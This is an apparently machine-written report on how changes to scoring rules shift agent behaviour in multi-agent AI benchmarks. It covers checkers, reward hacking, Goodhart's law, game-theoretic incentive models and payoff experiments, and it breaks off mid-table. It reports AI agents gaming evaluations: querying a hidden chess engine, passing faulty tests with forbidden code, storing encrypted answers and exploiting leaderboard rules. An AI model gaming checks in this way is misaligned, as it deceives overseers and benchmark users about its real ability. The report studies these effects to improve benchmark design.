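# How changing the scoring rules affects agents' behaviour in multi-agent benchmarks

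## What a scoring rule is and how a change to it moves results

In March 2026 the platform EinsteinArena opened a contest in which AI agents work on unsolved mathematics problems and a program called the checker scores every submission. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that they had to rewrite the checker for one problem after launch because ordinary computer arithmetic was not precise enough.

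An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing such programs. In a multi-agent benchmark, one agent's result or behaviour can depend on other agents, because they play each other, work together or share a public record. The scoring rule is everything that turns behaviour into a reported result. Organisers revise scoring rules to fix errors, shut out cheating or keep a test hard, often after agents have entered. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of evidence on AI progress, records revisions at several well-known benchmarks. It treats results as "versioned events, not timeless labels", which must be explicitly linked before anyone compares them over time.

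### How agents affect one another

Agents can interact within a single episode, such as a game or a team task. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes language models playing chess and the social-deduction game Werewolf. Each model has an Elo rating, computed from its results against rated opponents, so the rating depends on who else plays and how well. If a new rule leads one model to play more cautiously, its opponents' results change too, even if they play as before.

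Agents also influence one another's entries. On EinsteinArena, anyone can download the checkers and the best solutions, and agents discuss their attempts in a public forum. One problem there is to find the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. An agent called KawaiiCorgi refined a rival's promising submission into a valid arrangement of 594 spheres, one more than the previous record.

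Flaws can also spread through a shared record, which is a log, forum or leaderboard where agents can see one another's work and how the organisers judged it. If a checker accepts a bad entry, later agents can use it as an example, and correcting the checker does not remove it from the record.

Evidence from both settings is relevant, but much of the closest work on checkers tests agents one at a time on fixed tasks. This report labels such evidence as single-agent, because it cannot show how a change spreads from one agent to another.

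### The parts of a scoring rule

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, divide a benchmark protocol into four parts: the environment in which the agent acts, the way information flows, the scoring and the verification. The scoring assigns credit, while the verification provides evidence that the agent earned it in the intended way. Tracing a rule change requires a finer division, because organisers can alter the task statement, the checker, the reward function, the acceptance rule, the ranking rule, or what they tell agents about any of these.

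The task statement tells the agent what to do, and small edits to it can change behaviour a great deal. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated a chess test in which an agent plays a strong engine while a second engine is available on the same machine. Asking the second engine for moves counts as cheating. The original prompt described the aim as measuring the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. The new prompt referred to chess ability "with other players". With that one sentence changed, cheating fell from 90% to 15% of games for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The test involved a single agent, and each figure is based on twenty games.

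The checker, also called a verifier, grader or evaluator, decides whether work passes or what score it gets. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which also provides single-agent evidence, replaced its grader with a language model from a different family. The new grader ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher, so a pass mark set under the first grader would have been easier to reach under the second.

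The reward function is the numerical payoff that an agent trains on or has instructions to maximise. The kissing-number problem illustrates what this part can do, although here the organisers made their choice before launch. The mathematical condition is yes or no: the spheres overlap or they do not. With a yes-or-no payoff, a near miss would look the same to an agent as a hopeless attempt. Bianchi and colleagues used a continuous penalty instead:

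C(x) = Σ max(0, 2 − dᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs of spheres i and j,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of two spheres of radius 1. Each overlapping pair adds the depth of its overlap, and C = 0 marks a valid arrangement. Agents could now see progress. One long-lived family of solutions stood at 0.156, a new design cut the penalty to 0.0119, and later entries took it to zero. KawaiiCorgi replaced the published penalty with a smoother squared-error formula of its own, which it found easier to minimise. The payoff that an agent optimises can thus differ from the one that the organisers publish.

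An acceptance rule is the condition a submission must meet to appear on the leaderboard or to take first place. On EinsteinArena, a new leader must beat the old one by a minimum margin, which the organisers set separately for each problem so that rounding differences cannot change the leader. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of computer tasks that agents attempt alone, tightened its acceptance rule after its community found cheating. It began requiring a full log of every passing trial and running a judge model over those trials. Trials that had exploited a loophole, for instance by finding the solution online, would score zero. Scoring those trials zero also changes the checker, so the announcement altered two parts of the scoring rule.

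Sometimes a benchmark changes only its ranking rule, the method that combines many scores or matches into an ordering. Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. It now shows each model's raw rank beside a rank spread, the range of ranks that statistical uncertainty allows, but it did not change the scores or their confidence intervals. The best rank in a model's spread is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own.

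Other ranking choices have wider effects. The University of Michigan (2025) reports research on the Bradley-Terry method, which Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, adopted in December 2023. The researchers found the method accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons; otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. They also found that Elo rankings depended heavily on the settings users chose. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a knockout among eight models for a chess exhibition and a final leaderboard for which each pair of models played more than a hundred matches. A knockout can eliminate a strong model after one bad match.

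Finally, organisers can change only what agents know. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that passing the visible tests meant acceptance. Agents in teams, without that sentence and with nothing yet in their shared record, cheated in 4 of 68. The groups also differed in setting, but only 7% of agents working alone cheated in a separate experiment, so the sentence is the likelier cause.

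### Two effects inside one number

Suppose a benchmark adopts a stricter checker halfway through the year. The numbers below are invented.

| Entries | Rule used to score them | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Made before the change | Old | 70 |
| Made before the change | New | 55 |
| Made after the change | New | 63 |

The leaderboard shows the average falling from 70 to 63, a loss of 7 points. The middle row divides this change into two parts. Stored work that scored 70 under the old rule scores 55 under the new one. This difference of −15 is the re-scoring effect, the part of a score change that appears when the same stored behaviour is graded again. Entries made later average 63, which is 8 points above the re-scored work, so the total change is −15 + 8 = −7.

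The gain of 8 is harder to interpret. Some agents may now do the task properly because the new checker rejects a trick they used to rely on. Others may have found a flaw in the new checker that raises their scores without any improvement in their work. Both responses belong to the behavioural effect, the part of a score change that comes from agents acting differently because the rule changed. But later entries also tend to come from newer models, which might have scored higher under any rule. The weakest teams may also have dropped out, which would raise the average even if nobody had improved.

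The 8-point rise therefore doesn't show whether the agents' response to the rule raised or lowered scores. If newer models alone added 12 points, the agents' response lowered scores by 4. To get a cleaner estimate, researchers would need to run the same models over the same period and randomly assign a rule to each run.

The size of the re-scoring effect depends on which entries are re-scored. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the later entries would average 66 under the old rule. The new rule then lowers their average by only 3 points, compared with 15 for the earlier entries, because agents have already dropped much of what it penalises. An organiser who re-scored only recent entries would conclude that the change hardly mattered. Separating re-scoring from changes in behaviour is even less exact in games. Organisers can apply the new points to a stored match, but every move in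 it was a response to an opponent who was also playing for the old points.

Real audits can isolate the re-scoring effect. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, graded stored single-agent runs that the original pipeline had skipped, which raised one agent type's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 without any new runs. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using the term "taxonomy drift" for fixed responses that change category when evaluators revise a codebook while claiming to measure the same thing. The term excludes cases where a model gives a different response, which need fresh validation.

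Terminal-Bench's version numbers reflect this distinction. A new first number means that agents must run again because tasks, prompts or computing resources have changed. A new second number means that stored runs only need regrading because only the checker has changed. A new third number means that old results are still usable as they are. In the invented example, regrading recovers only the −15. Terminal-Bench changes the second number for fixes that eliminate reward hacks, but an agent that learns of such a fix may well act differently on its next run.

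### Reward hacking, Goodhart's law and specification drift

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training. They count an action as specification gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation function scores it highly.

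In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with the true reward, which people care about. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Hardly any proxy meets this condition, because across all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, it holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant.

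*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the agent with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In its example, autonomous vehicles rewarded for average speed block a motorway on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely. This counts as reward hacking because the true reward falls below what typical human drivers achieve.

These definitions differ on harmless shortcuts. An agent that copies a published answer may leave nobody worse off than an ordinary attempt would, so a definition that requires a loss of true reward can exclude this shortcut, while the two-part test includes it. The two-part test therefore suits benchmarks better, because the damage there is the misleading score. Shao and colleagues measure that damage as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score earned through the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In paired single-agent comparisons,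 they found gaps of 0.45 to 1.00.

Terminal-Bench uses a separate term, "cheating", for what human submitters do. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. A better checker might not have caught this, because the answers could be correct.

Goodhart's law is the broader claim that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, identify at least four mechanisms:

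- Regressional: the score tracks ability imperfectly, so choosing the top scorer also selects for luck and for whatever else the score picks up.
- Extremal: the score tracks ability over the ordinary range and comes apart from it under strong optimisation.
- Causal: score and ability go together without the score producing the ability, so pushing up the score leaves the ability where it was.
- Adversarial: agents with aims of their own learn what the measure rewards and supply it.

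In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model agents who incur a cost to distort their data because a prediction model will judge them. If the cost rises with the square of the distortion, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the prediction model's squared weights. Concentrating weight on one signal therefore produces more bias than spreading the same total weight over several. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a benchmark may end up measuring familiarity with its own structure.

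Specification drift occurs when organisers change a benchmark's rules repeatedly and what it measures gradually moves away from what it was first meant to measure. Goodhart's law, by contrast, can operate without any rule change. Specification drift is easy to miss because each change may be sensible on its own. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists a similar problem, "semantic drift", among the reasons to retire a benchmark.

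### Repairing a task and redefining it

A repair makes verdicts match what the benchmark was already meant to test. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists fixes to 28 of 89 tasks. Some tasks relied on external software that had changed since the benchmark's release. Others had resource limits that stopped valid solutions from finishing, or instructions that did not match the tests.

A redefinition changes what an agent must do to score well. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) rewrote the specifications that models had to follow in five scenarios and re-evaluated 12 models. Their scores changed, but their ranking stayed largely the same. These were single-agent tests, and the ranking might be less stable where one agent's response to a new rule changes what its rivals face.

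One release can contain both repairs and changes to what a score means. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that models had saturated, two that models refused, two with public solutions and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Correcting a faulty test is a repair. Dropping a task because every current model family solves it five times out of five keeps the benchmark useful for telling new models apart, but changes what an average score means.

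The meaning of a re-scored result depends on whether the rule change repaired the scoring or redefined the task. After a repair, the new grade corrects an error about the same task. After a redefinition, the old entries come from agents that never attempted the new task, so a 15-point drop is poor evidence that they could not do it. EinsteinArena made both kinds of change to the kissing-number problem. It repaired the scoring by using more precise arithmetic, but the spheres still had to fit without overlapping. It redefined the task when the organisers raised the required number of spheres from 594 to 604, so a perfect arrangement of 594 was no longer a solution.

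## What game theory and incentive models predict

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It can predict how a new scoring rule will change agents' behaviour, provided that they know the rule and do as well as they can under it. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding et al., 2026) describes a game by its players, their possible strategies, their payoffs and the information they have.

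A payoff is the number an agent receives for a given combination of everyone's strategies. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium every agent is already playing a best response, so none can gain by changing alone:

Uᵢ(σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ*) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative strategy σᵢ.

Here Uᵢ is agent i's expected payoff, σᵢ* is its equilibrium strategy, and σ₋ᵢ* represents the other agents' equilibrium strategies. A strategy can be pure, meaning the agent makes one fixed choice, or mixed, meaning it chooses among several at random.

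Hao and colleagues define an agent's deviation gain as the most it could add to its payoff by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. This suggests that researchers can test any rule change by calculating each agent's deviation gain from the old behaviour under the new rule. If any agent's gain is positive, the old behaviour is no longer stable.

### Changes that should leave behaviour alone

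If an organiser multiplies all of an agent's payoffs by ten, the expected payoff of every strategy is also multiplied by ten, so the agent's best strategy stays the same. The same holds for any positive constant, even a different one for each agent, and for adding a fixed amount to every payoff.

However, the constant has to multiply everything the agent cares about. If extra effort raises an agent's expected score by 2 points but uses computing time that the agent values at 5 points, the effort isn't worthwhile. If the organiser then multiplies only the score by ten, the same effort adds 20 points, while the computing time is still worth 5, so the agent should make the effort.

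*ARMS* (2026) proves that an organiser can change the reward function of a deterministic game without changing its Nash equilibria, as long as the new function ranks outcomes in the same order. This does not hold when outcomes depend on chance. An agent choosing between a certain 3 points and an even chance of 5 or nothing should take the 3, since the gamble averages 2.5. Raising the top payoff from 5 to 100 keeps the order of outcomes but raises the gamble's average to 50, so the agent should now gamble.

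Another harmless change is potential-based shaping, which adds small rewards along the way in tasks where the main reward comes late. The designer gives each state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how far the agent has got. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight the agent gives to reward that arrives one step later. Over a run of T steps the extras cancel in pairs, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can alter where it started. With γ = 1, entering a zone of potential 5 earns 5 points and leaving it costs 5, so going round in circles earns nothing. A plain bonus for entering would have no such safeguard. Skalse and colleagues cite a racing game in which a boat circled to collect power-ups instead of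 following the course.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) that potential-based reward shaping never changes a single agent's optimal policies. Devlin and Kudenko showed in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) that it also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when there are several agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds a converse result that if the extra reward is not potential-based, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibria.

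*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a potential-based reward preserves the equilibria however many of the agents receive it. The potential can also change during training, as it does in *MARS-RA* (2026), which relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko. The extra reward is then γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent occupies states s and s′. An organiser could therefore revise this kind of bonus partway through without changing the equilibria.

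All these results assume that agents maximise expected discounted reward, that the designer uses the same γ as the agents, and that the rest of the game is unchanged. They also concern what agents should do, not how an organiser ranks them. If entrants start from different states and the organiser publishes totals that include the shaping reward, each total includes a different −Φ(s₀) term, which could reorder the leaderboard.

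Even when a scoring change preserves the equilibria, agents may reach them at different speeds or settle on a different one, because learning agents try actions and adjust rather than calculate equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko showed that reward shaping is equivalent to giving a learner different initial estimates of each action's value. This changes what the learner tries first, and in their experiments it could change the joint behaviour the agents settled on.

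In a small coordination game, two agents each choose A or B. They get 10 points each if both choose A, 6 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. An agent should choose A only if it thinks its partner is more than 37.5% likely to do the same, so a few early experiences can decide the outcome by moving that estimate above or below 37.5%.

The scale of payoffs can also affect how learning programs behave. Many of these programs choose at random, favouring actions with higher estimated payoffs. Under the common softmax formula, an agent picks the better of two actions 88% of the time when their payoffs differ by 2. Dividing all payoffs by ten lowers this to 55%, and multiplying them by ten makes the choice almost certain. Payoff-scaling experiments can show whether language models respond similarly.

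### One game under three rules

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows what their choices earn under three scoring rules, with the first player's result given first.

| Moves | Points | Own points minus opponent's | Best single score, if they are teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | +5, −5 | 5 |
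| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma scored by points, defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore the best response to either move, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would earn 3 points instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

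A tournament that adds up points over many rounds and opponents changes this. Tit for tat, for example, is a reciprocating strategy that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. In a ten-round match, two tit-for-tat players score 30 points each. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat scores 9 and the defector 14, while two constant defectors score 10 each. An entrant who faces 2 tit-for-tat players and 18 constant defectors would total 222 points by playing tit for tat and 208 by always defecting. In ten-round matches, tit for tat earns more than constant defection once more than one opponent in 17 plays it.

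Cooperation also depends on whether players know when the match will end. If they know that round ten is the last, a player facing tit for tat can defect in that round and score 32 instead of 30. An opponent who expects this has no reason to cooperate in round ten either, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If each round is instead followed by another with a fixed probability, tit for tat is a best response to itself when that probability is at least two thirds. An organiser who announces the length of a match therefore changes the incentives, even if the payoffs stay the same.

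If each player's score is their own points minus the opponent's, a two-player match becomes zero-sum. One player's gain is the other's loss, so mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection. Against tit for tat, a constant defector takes a 5-point lead in the first round and keeps that lead for the rest of the match. The entrant who faced 20 opponents would now score −90 with tit for tat, which came out ahead on total points, and +10 by always defecting.

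If the prize goes to the best single entry and a team may submit several, the team can benefit from having some entries sacrifice points to help another. When two teammates both cooperate in a round, each scores 3. If one cooperates while the other defects, their combined score falls from 6 to 5, but the defector scores 5. In ten-round matches, an entry with four helpers could collect 200 points from them, compared with 120 if they all cooperated. Teammates need to recognise one another, for instance through an agreed sequence of opening moves, which takes a few rounds. Entries from the University of Southampton used this approach in a 2004 tournament.

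### When a measure can mislead

The prize for the best single entry rewards a proxy, because the organiser wants to find the strongest strategy but measures the highest score, which a team can raise by adding helpers. A proxy is hackable if raising it can lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues show that this depends on what the proxy leaves out, using the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because it never gives the worse of two cleaning plans a higher score. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives cleaning the attic a score of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms a score of 0, although the owner values cleaning those two rooms twice as much.

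Ignoring small differences in value can be safe up to a point. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the attic and bedroom are worth only 2.5 together.

These robots have only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that includes at least two with different patterns of behaviour. If agents can mix policies freely, the only unhackable proxies are constant rewards and those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score almost as well as the best one doesn't change this. Organisers therefore have a reason to restrict what agents may do as well as refine the score. However,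 the result shows only that hacking is possible, and an agent may never find the policies on which a hackable proxy goes wrong.

A series of revisions can also produce a hackable scoring rule even when each revision is unhackable relative to the one before. In the first version of the cleaning example, the proxy that counts two rooms is unhackable relative to the full list of three, and the proxy that counts only the attic is unhackable relative to the one that counts two. Yet the attic-only proxy is hackable relative to the full list. An organiser who checked each new rule only against the previous one would approve both changes. This small example of specification drift suggests comparing every revision with the benchmark's original purpose.

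*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five kinds of failure that need several parties, including accidental steering and coordination failure. In accidental steering, agents together push a system into a condition that at least one of them did not anticipate. For example, if most posts on a shared forum describe one type of solution, a newcomer may wrongly infer that nothing else works. Coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when two teammates rewrite the same file.

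The other three involve an opponent. In adversarial misalignment, an agent exploits gaps in another agent's model of the situation. In input spoofing and filtering, an agent feeds a rival false or selected evidence, such as invented test results in a shared record. In goal co-option, an agent gains control of a system that another depends on, which in a benchmark could be the checker. A more accurate checker alone would do little about the forum or the invented results.

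### Many attempts at one flaw

Large contests are also good at finding rare errors. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw in the checker, and 2,000 agents each make one independent attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

With 100 attempts, the chance of finding the flaw at least once would be about 10%. If a repair made the flaw ten times harder to find, the chance with 2,000 attempts would fall to 18%, which is still high for an error that a single tester would almost never see.

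The calculation depends on the attempts being independent, but agents built on the same model may all overlook the same thing. In the extreme case, if the 2,000 attempts come from 20 models and every copy of a model behaves identically, there are effectively only 20 attempts, and the chance falls to 2%. A varied group of agents is therefore a better test of a checker than a large but uniform one.

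On average, 2,000 independent attempts would produce two flawed entries. If agents work one after another and can read a shared record, the first discovery matters much more because later agents can copy it. It has an even chance of coming within the first 693 attempts. If it comes on attempt 693 and one in ten of the remaining 1,307 agents copies it, the record gains about 131 flawed copies. A quick repair after the discovery would prevent most of them.

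### Duplicates, luck and minimum margins

A ranking rule can mislead even when the checker scores each match correctly. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that duplicate agents distort Elo ratings. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors, and all pairs play equally often, the three have equal ratings. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent it always beats and A another it always loses to. The Elo ratings that best fit the new results put B about 183 points above A, which implies that B should beat A roughly three times in four, even though B always loses to A.

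Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a remedy. It treats the evaluation as a game in which two players each choose an agent to represent them, finds the equilibrium mix of agents, and scores each agent by its average result against that mix. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads weight most evenly. In the example, A and B each receive a weight of one third and the two copies of C share the remaining third, so all four agents score zero, as the original three would. A drawback is that an agent that beats all the others receives all the weight, so every other agent's score depends only on its result against that one.

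Duplicates also affect language-model rankings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added ten copies of whichever model most helped each target. Most targets rose one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th.

A developer can also gain by submitting copies of its own model, because each copy receives its own votes and so has another chance of a lucky score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in rankings that rest on a limited number of votes. If ten developers have equally good models, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them submits its model five times, it has five of the fourteen entries and a 36% chance. On Arena, the first-placed model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, so a little luck could move a model many places. In simulations based on Arena's published scores, some models gained seven or more places from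 a single copy.

Private testing gives developers a similar advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had allowed a few providers to test many variants and publish only the best score. If ten variants are equally good and chance typically shifts a rating by 10 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 15 points stronger than it is.

Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models before seeing the votes, and that no model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer submits two identical copies, a higher score for the second then no longer helps when the first scores low by chance. Hays and colleagues prove that submitting extra copies brings almost no gain when there are enough models and votes. But under this rule, a developer that cares mainly about the ranking of open models might rank its open model above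 a slightly better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open model's score.

Acceptance rules can also limit the effect of luck. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies contests in which entrants see their score on hidden test data after each submission. On a test of 2,000 yes-or-no questions, random guesses typically score within about 1.1 percentage points of 50%. An entrant can submit many sets of random guesses, keep those that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. Each kept set holds a little information about the hidden answers, so the combined score rises even though the entrant has learned nothing about the task.

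Under Blum and Hardt's rule, a leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a minimum margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again and learns very little from a small difference. They prove that this keeps the leaderboard close to the entrants' true performance, with an error that shrinks roughly as the cube root of the number of test questions and grows only slowly with the number of submissions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) similarly concludes that a developer claiming a record should lead by more than luck typically adds to the top score. Halving the amount luck adds takes about four times as many tasks.

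A minimum margin hides real improvements that are smaller than the margin. But in contests with public solutions, it can stop an agent from taking the lead by copying the best entry and making a trivial change, and EinsteinArena's threshold may also have this effect. A margin does not protect against a flaw in the checker, because a trick that exploits the flaw to add 20 points still clears a 2-point margin.

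### Organisers and entrants as players

Several recent models treat the benchmark as a game. In *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026), the organiser first chooses an evaluation procedure, and developers then decide how much effort to put into training aimed at the benchmark. Each developer receives a reward that depends on its rank, minus the cost of its effort.

Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and the second-placed developer can overtake the first at a cost of 2. Overtaking raises its reward by 6, so it does. The former leader now has the same reason to respond. Eventually another step would cost one of them more than it would gain, and that developer stops spending altogether, because spending that does not improve its rank is wasted. The other can then cut back too, which brings the cost of overtaking back down. Chen and colleagues prove that this contest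 has no equilibrium in pure strategies whenever overtaking a neighbour costs less than the difference in reward. If overtaking costs at least that much for every pair of neighbours, making no extra effort is an equilibrium, and the ranking reflects the models' underlying ability.

Changing which ranks earn a prize should change where agents compete hardest. If only first place counts and the organiser then starts rewarding the top ten equally, the strongest competition shifts from first place to the boundary between tenth and eleventh.

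Chen and colleagues recommend a different change, tune-before-test, in which the organiser trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. Further training then brings smaller gains, so a model needs more of it to overtake a rival. They tested this on five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model with Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without common training, 18 additional training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 common steps, the estimated number needed rose to 384,668. That figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the actual training runs, so its exact size means little, but the increase follows from the diminishing returns seen in those runs. Tune-before-test also partly redefines the task, because the score now reflects how well a model adapts to the training data.

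Switching to a ranking rule that turns narrow leads into near-certain wins can destabilise competition that was stable under a smoother rule. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) assume that developers care about their share of wins, which rises smoothly as a model improves. If returns on investment diminish fast enough, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists. In one example, a developer whose model leads by z wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−τz)), and each unit of investment costs α. A larger τ means that a small lead decides more matches. Once τ exceeds 4α, the pure-strategy equilibrium disappears, because a developer that is behind prefers either to overtake its rival or to give up.

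The weights a benchmark gives to different skills also affect where developers put their effort. In the model by Raman and colleagues, giving coding more weight makes improvements in coding more valuable to every developer. Their data from Arena fit the broader idea that developers respond to competition. When a developer trailed by 10 more points in a category, its next major release improved by 4.8 points more in that category. They note that this does not show that the leaderboard caused the improvement.

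Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, calculate what weights an organiser should choose if labs will respond to them. For a single test item the answer is

v* = xw / (x + rs),

where w is the item's value to society, x measures how easily effort improves it, s is the noise in the result and r is the lab's aversion to risk. If w = 1, x = 4 and rs = 1, the best weight is 0.8. If the noise quadruples, it falls to 0.5. The usual practice of weighting all items equally ignores these differences. In experiments with small language models, the authors found that fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve about half of the items, while more pretraining was cheapest for only 14%. They conclude that equal weights steer labs towards what fine-tuning can fix.

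The models give different results for large prizes. In Chen and colleagues' model, a bigger gap between ranks gives developers more reason to train for the test. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) finds that more unequal prizes reduce gaming. The results differ because the models include different kinds of effort. Chen and colleagues include only training that raises the benchmark score, so a larger prize can only encourage more of it. Qiu and colleagues let contestants divide their time between creative work and routine tuning, and more unequal prizes lead them to do more creative work. Nearly 1,500 scripts from human contestants on the competition site Kaggle support this distinction, since stronger contestants used more creative techniques than weaker ones but about as many routine techniques. An organiser thinking of raising the top prize should therefore ask whether entrants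 have a real way to improve or only a way to fit the test.

Penalties can change behaviour in cases where prizes don't. *Gaperon* (2025) models developers who can include test data in their training. Each gains in proportion to how much more test data it uses than the others, but also incurs losses, which include some reduction in general ability and the risk of detection. If the gain per unit of test data is no larger than the direct loss, nobody uses any. If the gain is larger and the penalties are too small, everyone may use the same amount, which leaves no one ahead and all of them worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. An organiser can change the outcome by making scores less sensitive to such training or by detecting it more often.

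Computational complexity is a weaker defence against rigging. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models a benchmark as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates. Training on a dataset counts as bribing a voter. In the worst case, no efficient method can find the cheapest set of datasets to bribe, but a developer can still rig the benchmark with any sufficient set it can afford.

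### Whether agents notice the rule and optimise it

All these predictions assume that players know the rule and pursue their payoff, and theory cannot establish whether real agents do either. That probably depends on how the agents are exposed to the rule. An agent in training responds to a new reward function even if nobody describes the function to it, because the rewards change its behaviour directly. A language model that is no longer being trained responds only to what it can read in its prompt or a shared record, or infer from feedback. Human developers may read about the new rule and build a different agent.

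A model given the payoff formula may still not play the equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In the two-player version, the Nash equilibrium is for each to bid 0.5, for a net payoff of 0.5 each. If both bid only 0.1, they receive the same shares and a net payoff of 0.9 each. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round settled on the Nash equilibrium. They moved to low bids when the prompt instead covered ten rounds, explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and suggested how to signal cooperation.

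The formula for each round's payoff was the same in both cases. The longer horizon gave agents some reason to cooperate, but the second prompt also told them how to cooperate, so the result may reflect following instructions as much as strategy. In related tests, agents with the longer horizon but no such advice changed their moves only slowly, and their final moves depended on their random first moves. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, their play became unstable and varied with the language model used.

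## Experiments that change rewards and payoffs

Researchers can test how a reward affects behaviour by changing only the payoffs and keeping the game and the agents the same. Early experiments of this kind used agents that learn by trial and error. In recent ones, researchers describe the payoffs to language models and record how the models play.

### Competition and cooperation in Pong

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained pairs of agents to play Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The agents learned using only the screen image and the rewards. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring.

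A player that missed the ball always lost 1 point. The researchers varied the other player's reward for scoring, ρ, from +1 to −1. At +1 the game is zero-sum, so each player's total reward equals its lead. At −1, both players lose 1 point when either misses, so they do best by keeping the ball in play. They trained a pair of players for 12.5 million time steps at each value of ρ and then recorded ten games.

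| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
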